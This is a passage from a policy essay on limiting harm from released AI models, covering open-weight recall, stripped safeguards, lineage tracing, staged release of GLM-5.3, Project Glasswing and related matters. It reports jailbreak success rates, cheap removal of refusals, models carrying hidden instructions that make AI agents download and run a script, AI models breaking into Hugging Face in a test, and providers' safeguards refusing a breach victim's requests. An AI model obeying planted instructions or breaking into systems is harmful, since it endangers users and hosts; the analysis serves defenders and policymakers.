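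The 24-hour disclosure goes to law enforcement or another suitable authority, which might be able to warn the other hospitals. The fuller reports are mostly for officials. California and New York exempt them from public records requests and will publish anonymous summaries once a year. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports confidentially through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help a state without its own reporting law. But a hospital with malware heading towards it can't wait for any of this, so the developer should call the hospitals it can identify from its logs as soon as it finds the attack at hour 30, and send every customer a revised notice the same afternoon.

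## Limiting the spread of open weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that discovers a hazard in an open-weight model can change the files it offers for download, but not the copies people already have, which can be numerous. Casper and colleagues reported over 3 million monthly downloads for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Automated systems, which often download the same files repeatedly, probably account for many of them. But if only one download in a hundred produced a copy that somebody kept, the model would gain 30,000 lasting copies a month.

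Whoever runs a copy of an open model decides which safeguards it has. Even removing the trained refusals takes only a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can face the same attack, but it can detect the attempt and cut the customer off. The developer of an open model doesn't see the attempt. Its safety tests cover only the version it released, and nobody has to test a derivative before people start using it.

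Further training can also add abilities. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. The score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for real vulnerabilities, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had weights that further training could make much better at hacking, although few could have matched Z.ai's training.

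How much a developer can still do depends largely on whether the people running the model want to remove the hazard. A company whose customer service bot flatters people will welcome a fix, but a criminal who uses the model to write malware will avoid one.

### Taking the files down

The most obvious response is to delist the model. A developer can delete its own files from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, and the platform can remove files that others uploaded.

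Developers withdrew two well-known open-weight models in 2024. In April a Microsoft team released the language model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights, and then reposted them. In August the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had helped to develop, from Hugging Face without saying why. The model was nearly two years old and had been widely copied. The removal mostly inconvenienced programmers whose software fetched the model from Runway's page, until they switched to a copy under another account.

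Neither withdrawal affected derivative models. This matters especially for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A platform can also remove derivatives, if it is willing to. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. In early October Hugging Face took down one of these, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other accounts also promoted models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer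 questions about why it had removed the first model and left the others.

The platform's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stripping a model's safeguards doesn't prove that it was designed for either, so in practice enforcement seems to depend heavily on how the uploader describes the model, and an uploader can avoid the rule by choosing a milder name. A rule based on how models behave would be harder to evade. The platform could, for example, run a standard set of harmful requests on the most popular derivatives of the most capable models, and require identity checks for the models that comply. It couldn't test every model, since it hosts more than 3 million.

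People who make or study models stripped of their safeguards disagree about whether platforms should host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the result is simply an "answering machine" and that most demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities but thinks free distribution creates obvious risks. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, also quotes Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make safeguards easy to remove, would like people to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

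One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Taking down these ready-made versions won't stop determined criminals, who can remove the safeguards themselves, but it makes misuse at least slightly harder for unskilled attackers.

Delisting works best against exact copies of a file that nobody wants. In November 2026 the security firm malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three carried hidden instructions to make AI agents download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the five had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them all by 29 November, but that day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Ollama, another distribution service, still offered an identical copy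 of one malicious file. KIberblick had recognised the copy by its hash.

Platforms could close that gap by sharing the hashes of files they remove. This would also catch unaltered re-uploads of a withdrawn model, but not a version that somebody had compressed or trained further. Anyone who had already downloaded one of the five malicious models still had it, so they needed a warning.

### Publishing corrected weights

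A developer can also publish a repaired version and ask people to switch. This helps those who switch if the repair works, but it doesn't stop attackers, who can keep the old version or remove the new refusals.

One way to estimate adoption is to compare recent downloads of the old and new versions. Hugging Face displays a count for the last month on each model's page. On 6 September, nine days after the weights came out, the page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads. Suppose GLM-5.2 had 100,000 in the same period. The newer model's share of new downloads would be:

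410,074 ÷ (410,074 + 100,000) ≈ 80%

That wouldn't mean 80% of users had switched. Somebody who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and still runs it every day adds nothing to the September count, while an automated system that fetches GLM-5.3 every night adds 30. Derivatives have their own pages and are counted separately. By 6 September people had published 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and 3 fine-tuned ones, and a repair to the original would reach none of them until somebody rebuilt them. A developer should therefore add up the downloads of a whole family of models and follow the share for several months after a fix.

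Users mostly switch because a new model is better at their work, so a developer that wants people to adopt a safety repair would do well to include it in an upgrade they would want anyway. The same incentive can also lead users to adopt a more dangerous model. People who moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 for its coding also got a model much better at exploiting software.

### Guard models and licences

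Many developers supply their weights with a guard model, a small separate model that screens requests and answers, much like the safety classifiers around Claude. Whoever runs the weights can leave it out, but Tse and colleagues think it still prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated attackers and gives deployers a starting point for their own protections. Once a hazard is known, a deployer can also often add an updated guard model to an existing derivative without repeating the fine-tuning on new weights.

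According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic's researchers tested the model a month after its weights were released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. In a separate set of tests, after the researchers had removed the restrictions altogether, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting models of this kind, so an independent repetition would be valuable, though compliance after the restrictions are removed is what one would expect of any open model.

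A licence can forbid harmful uses on paper, but most popular open models have one that doesn't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, on 61.4% of the top 500 models. Only 17.8% had custom licences with rules about use. Permissive licences grant broad rights without such rules, so a list of forbidden uses would contradict them. They are also hard to revoke, and the Apache licence is irrevocable, so a developer that discovers a hazard can put stricter terms on its next release but not on copies people already have.

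Some developers combine the two approaches. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open Swiss model whose developers use the Apache licence but also make people agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading. Such an agreement won't stop a criminal, but if the developer also collects contact details, it can warn people when something goes wrong. The warning would reach only those who used the official download page, since the Apache licence lets them pass the model on.

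Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 has a narrower condition. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which probably already have the best security teams, but exempts small hosts and anyone who runs the model privately.

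Even a strict licence tends to disappear as people build on one another's models. Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. They found that public evidence of a restriction on use had a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps, where fine-tuning a model is one step and merging the result with another model would be a second. At that rate, the share of evidence left after *n* steps is:

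0.5^(n ÷ 1.31)

This comes to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of the descendants lacked enough public information to determine which restrictions applied. Most of this is probably carelessness, because uploaders have to restate the terms by hand each time. A platform could copy the parent's terms to the new page automatically, but only if the uploader had named the parent.

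### Companies that run the model for others

Few people can run the largest open models at home. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB of memory as the minimum for running it, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users therefore pay a company to run the model on its servers. For them, an open model is much like a hosted one, because the company can add a new safety classifier in an afternoon, check customers' identities, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Tse and colleagues consider these companies and the platforms that distribute models the main places where anyone can still control access.

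A developer that finds a hazard should probably contact the biggest of these companies first, because they can protect many people quickly and search their logs for attacks. But if even one host doesn't block a technique, attackers can move there. They can also rent bare servers and load the weights themselves, in which case the company that owns the servers normally doesn't see their prompts.

People who accept a compressed version of a model also need less powerful hardware, and smaller models run on a laptop. Pressure on hosting companies therefore works best for the largest models, and even then mostly against people without much money or expertise.

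### Tracing derivatives

Somebody has to find a model's derivatives before warning their makers or asking a platform to remove them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about which model they were built from. File hashes can't identify derivatives because they match only unmodified copies.

The same paper describes how to reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone:

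1. Measure the distance between the weights of each pair of models. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so close relatives have similar weights.
2. Work out which of two relatives came first. During broad training, the number of unusually large or small weights grows, and during specialised training it shrinks.
3. Find the tree that connects all the models with the least total distance while respecting these directions.

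*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a newer method, a score that identifies a model's descendants even after fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some weights) or compression. The score also stayed stable when the researchers disguised a model by rearranging its weights in ways that don't change what it does. It separates descendants from distilled models, which are new models trained to imitate another model's answers. Distillation can pass on dangerous behaviour without any shared weights, so an investigator looking for every model with a particular hazard would still have to test distilled models directly.

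Developers can also plant a fingerprint in the weights before release so that they can recognise derived models later. Tse and colleagues write that people can defeat fingerprints and lineage tests with some effort, but that both make anonymous misuse harder.

Lineage tests require access to the weights, so they can't find a copy on a criminal's private server. They could help a platform find public descendants of a faulty model and notify their owners. A high score on a lineage test doesn't establish that a descendant still has the hazard, since further training may have removed it, or that its maker has broken any rule.

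### Procurement bans

Governments and large companies can refuse to buy products that contain a particular model. In February 2025, for example, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from government devices for security reasons. Such a ban protects the buyer and can also lead suppliers to drop the model from the products they sell to everyone, because maintaining a separate version for the government costs money.

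A government procurement ban doesn't affect attackers, because it only binds suppliers. Suppliers may also break the ban unknowingly if they use a derivative of the model that has a new name and no recorded parent. To catch this, a buyer could ask suppliers for the exact files in their products and run a lineage test to check whether they derive from the banned model. The ban should state which hazard it addresses and what evidence would end it. Otherwise, it may outlast the problem or cover related models that are harmless.

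### When a released model becomes unacceptable

Developers of open models have lacked an agreed procedure for all this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in several countries, found no common standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published with Z.ai in November 2026 is an attempt to supply one. It sorts models into three zones:

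- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have stripped or maliciously trained. The developer can release the weights in full.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or approved users, or offers it as a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
- **Red.** The risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

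Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider the settings where people will use the model, the attackers who could get it, and what those attackers could make it do after further training. Developers are to weigh these factors against society's ability to withstand the resulting harm. Because outsiders can modify an open model and nobody can monitor it, a developer should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

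A model can therefore change zones after release without any change to its weights. Someone might find a cheaper way to train it for attacks, or a new group of attackers might start using it. If a released model moves into the red zone, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses", because the developer can't reverse the release. It suggests monitoring publicly hosted derivatives, sharing early warnings and putting access controls on distribution platforms. But it doesn't specify who declares a model red, how quickly platforms should act, or what they should do if they disagree with the developer.

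Which responses make sense depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | Most useful responses | Who remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Remove exact copies from every platform; warn everyone who downloaded it | People who miss the warning |
| A harmful tendency, such as flattery | Publish corrected weights; trace derivatives and notify their makers | Users of derivatives that nobody maintains |
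| A jailbreak of products built on the model | Update the guard model; add filters at hosting companies | People who run their own copy and want the jailbreak to work |
| A dangerous ability | Remove ready-made stripped versions; check identities at hosting companies; protect likely targets | Skilled groups with their own hardware |

The last row is the weakest, and it covers the framework's main case. A red rating after release would be most useful as an early warning to defenders and a reason not to publish the next model in the series.

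### The staged release of GLM-5.3

A staged release lets a developer look for hazards while it still controls the weights. GLM-5.3 is the framework's example. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners tested it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the most sensitive functions were at first open only to these partners and verified users. Before publishing the full weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

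The two-week delay let Z.ai add safeguards, but it gave defenders very little time. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days just to fix a flaw. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Many of those would still have been unpatched when the weights came out.

Important outside tests also came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, 20 and 32 days after the release. Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards, but by then nobody could recall the weights. A developer that planned a staged release around such tests would first give the weights to several outside teams, let them remove the safeguards, and publish the weights only after seeing what the model could do without them.

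The framework came out after GLM-5.3. Read strictly, it would have allowed the model's full release only if even versions stripped of their safeguards posed a broadly acceptable risk. Z.ai presumably thought they did, while Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Z.ai helped write the framework and also profits from its own releases, so it would help if someone else classified the risk. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to require security reviews for frontier open models. The voluntary American review apparently leaves out open models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

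OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their models with the strongest hacking skills and haven't set a date for ending that requirement, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lasting restrictions make it possible to correct a model later, but they leave the companies to decide which defenders get help.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the next model

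A developer that can't repair an open model may still be able to avoid the same hazard in its successor. The most durable method so far seems to be filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Methods applied after a model has learned hazardous knowledge tend to leave that knowledge in place. Refusal training teaches a model not to share what it knows. "Unlearning" is meant to erase the knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that it has mostly just hidden it, and that a tiny amount of further training on unrelated material has been enough to undo the best methods. In the studies they cite, models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material resisted malicious training far better and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

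Casper and colleagues describe a system for filtering training data that needed less than 1% of the computing power used for the training itself, although it also threw out many harmless documents. How well filtering works depends on the subject and the implementation. Removing whole scientific fields related to biological weapons has worked well in several studies, but filtering narrow topics hasn't produced durable protection, and neither has filtering meant to make a model less toxic or more likely to refuse. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

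Filtering also can't stop somebody from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it. It works poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For GLM-5.3, filtering the original training data probably wouldn't have been enough. Z.ai deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities during post-training, and more of its hacking ability emerged there than the company had expected. Z.ai could have left out that practice, but the model would have been less useful to defenders.

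### What openness gives in return

Open weights cannot be recalled, which makes them dangerous but is also one of their main attractions. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, British hospitals and companies lost access overnight. Nobody can cut off an organisation running its own copy of an open model in this way. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

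Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and study how a model works inside. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small language communities can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. Security teams sometimes need an open model urgently. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

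Supporters of openness add that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, which applies the idea of capability gain to a whole model by comparing it with what attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI made this comparison before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well, which suggests that the release added little. OpenAI's researchers accepted, however, that it could add some biological capability.

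The argument is sound, but the answer depends on whether the baseline includes closed models' safeguards as well as their abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open models therefore added no new ability, but the closed models had classifiers, account monitoring and in some cases a list of approved users. An open model of equal ability gives attackers the same help without these safeguards, so its marginal risk is higher than a comparison of ability alone would indicate. How much higher depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, which varies a lot between companies.

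Starting in April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group, but by late August anyone with enough hardware could get nearly the same ability from GLM-5.3 without restrictions. In Anthropic's tests on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The four months of limited access still gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

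Marginal risk can also accumulate unnoticed. If each new open model is compared only with the last one, every release may look like a small step, even if the total increase over two years is large. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2025, would make the trend visible.

Little public evidence of catastrophic harm from GLM-5.3 has emerged so far. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to it by 6 October, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is some evidence, but 39 days is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to finish their work. Investigators would also find it hard to identify the model behind an attack, because the attacker's copy sends no logs.

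## Protecting the systems and people a model could be used to harm

When a model can't be changed, or copies of it are already on other people's computers, the remaining option is to make misuse fail. An attacker gains nothing from a software flaw that has already been patched, and a recipe for a virus is much less useful if no company will supply the DNA. These protections work against every model, including those not yet released. But they have to be put in place by software maintainers, hospitals and DNA suppliers, most of whom had no say in the release.

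If a jailbreak gives many more people the ability to attack computers, CNAS recommends that the US government help strengthen the systems they would probably attack.

### Giving defenders the model first

The largest attempt so far is Project Glasswing. From April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

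In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with this reach makes sense because one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but it does little for a hospital that depends on an old system built only for that hospital. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

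### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
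| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 still outstanding, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, and some reports it sends without an outside check are wrong.

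In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code move faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Many flaws also wait to be reported to maintainers. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report them all. Anthropic therefore holds a list of thousands of flaws that maintainers may not know about, and attackers could exploit those flaws if they stole the list.

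Critics doubt that the totals mean much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

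These criticisms are compatible with Anthropic's claim that about 94% of reviewed findings are real, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. But inflated ratings make it harder for a volunteer with 50 reports to pick the five that matter. More accurate ratings and ready-made patches would probably now protect people better than searching for more flaws. Anthropic seems to agree, since it plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

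### The PHP emergency

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. Installing one became urgent in October 2026 for users of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report by OffSeq, a company that runs decoy servers, describes two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Word of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready.

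- **17 October.** Security companies see the first attempts to use the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **20 October.** The first such request reaches OffSeq's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix.
- **21 October.** PHP's maintainers release the fixes, and mass activity begins shortly afterwards.
- **26 October.** Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reports a further flaw that won't get an emergency patch.
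- **23 November.** A related flaw has reopened the same path of attack, according to Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

Counts of attempted break-ins don't measure how many succeeded. OffSeq's decoys, for example, only recorded requests and could not be broken into, so their records don't show how many real servers attackers got into.

Attackers had a head start of up to four days, and some servers may never get the fix. The flaws affected versions back to PHP 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for 7.4 and later, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the small team of maintainers had already known of one bug for two years before the leak.

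### When safeguards block the defenders

Defenders need models to respond to attacks as well as to find flaws. After Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, it used GLM-5.2, and many people took this as proof that safeguards on American models had stopped a victim from defending itself.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely confirms the story. Staff first sent the attack records to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, where it helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused or say whether it had asked any provider for special access. The refusals came after Hugging Face had discovered the attack, largely with the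 help of another AI system that checks its security alerts.

David Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. He also claimed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. His view calls for some caution because his business is built on open models. In its own post, the company is milder and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

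The attack is also evidence for safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had deliberately reduced its models' refusals and left off the usual classifiers for the test in which they broke in. If every user had such a model, Hugging Face would presumably face more break-ins.

An investigator and an attacker may submit exactly the same malicious code, so closer analysis of requests can't settle this conflict, and the provider has to know who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for approved security professionals. OpenAI has a similar program but admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Likely targets should apply in advance, and providers could run an emergency desk to verify victims within an hour or so.

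Even with approved access, Hugging Face would have had to send records that included stolen credentials outside the company. Running GLM-5.2 in-house avoided this. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. Smaller organisations that can't afford the hardware could arrange this through a security firm.

### Replacing weak cryptography

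Some flaws can't be patched by correcting a program. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems with no publicly known fast solution. If somebody finds a shortcut, everyone has to switch to encryption based on a different problem.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography. In a joint statement, they say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. As a remedy, they support post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The new standards rest on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses.

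Keeping the methods secret does defenders fairly little harm in the short run, since they have to make the same switch however the attack works. But it prevents outside cryptographers from checking how urgent the switch is.

A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had addressed the general question in an article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which the joint statement cites with approval. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also credits decades of open inquiry and peer review for the strength of modern cryptography. The companies can't benefit from that kind of review while their methods stay secret, but they could agree to publish once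 the most important systems have switched.

Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030 and that Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. US officials said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but waiting is still unsafe. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

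An adversary who stores encrypted messages can read them whenever the encryption fails. Let *S* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *M* the years until its owner switches, and *B* the years until somebody can break the old scheme. Some messages will be exposed if:

S + M > B

Suppose a hospital replaces its encryption in four years and its records must stay secret for 20. To protect a record sent just before the switch, the old encryption must remain unbroken for 24 years from now. Switching sooner protects future messages but not those an adversary has already copied.

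The new schemes may also need replacing eventually. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Goldwasser notes that the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use, so there is no reason to delay adopting the schemes. But it makes sense to build systems in which engineers can replace the encryption without redesigning everything else.

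### Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks

In biology, the closest equivalent to patching a server is refusing to supply dangerous DNA. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a close match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before making it. Screening works whichever model, if any, advised the customer.

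Screening DNA orders has several gaps. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. Biological design software may be able to change a sequence enough to avoid a match while preserving its function. Screening also can't stop somebody who already has a sample of the pathogen. Suppliers can close some of these gaps by sharing information about suspicious orders and by predicting what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles.

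If prevention fails, early detection can limit the harm. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in waste water or patients' samples, which may reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise a pattern. People then need tests, protective equipment, treatments and perhaps a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Giving vaccine researchers early access to a model might shorten the design stage, but they would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

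### Comparing the time scales

Defenders who get a restricted model first have a head start until a similar model becomes freely available. On AISI's estimate for open weights, that would take four to eight months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software, on 28 August, less than three months after that forecast and 143 days after Glasswing began.

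| Defence | Time needed | Fast enough for a lead of four to eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| A company fixes flaws in its own software | Often days or weeks | Usually |
| Volunteers fix open-source software | Two weeks on average for early serious fixes, but most reported flaws remain open | For some projects |
| Owners update or replace old equipment | Often years, and some can't update it at all | No |
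| Organisations switch to post-quantum cryptography | Until 2027 for the two AI companies, 2030 for the US government | No |
| Scientists develop a vaccine for a new disease | About 11 months in the fastest large case | No |

In September, soon after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic publicly counted only 421 patched open-source flaws, and Garrity could find 202 of them in the company's detailed records. Glasswing gave well-staffed companies a head start, but most of the flaws it found in volunteers' software were still unpatched when anyone with enough hardware could search for them. For those projects, paying more people to write and install patches may help as much as delaying the next model.

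Outsiders can't use the four-to-eight-month lead to estimate how soon an open model might find the same cryptographic weaknesses, because Anthropic and OpenAI found them with unreleased models and haven't revealed when. For biology, a lead helps only if governments and suppliers use the time to prepare screening, detection and stocks of equipment before an outbreak.

Some people have no practical way to protect themselves. If a woman's photograph was already online, she couldn't make it resistant to editing before somebody gave it to Grok, and a person flattered by a chatbot may not notice that anything is wrong. Platforms can remove abusive images and doctors can warn patients about bad advice, but usually only after the model has done some harm.

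## Government orders and liability for harm

Most of the responses described so far depend on a developer, a platform or a hospital choosing to act. A government can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and a court can later make the developer pay for harm. Developers may also act sooner to avoid paying.

### The export-control letter

In June 2026 the United States had no law written for recalling an AI model. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies only to that company and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the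 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

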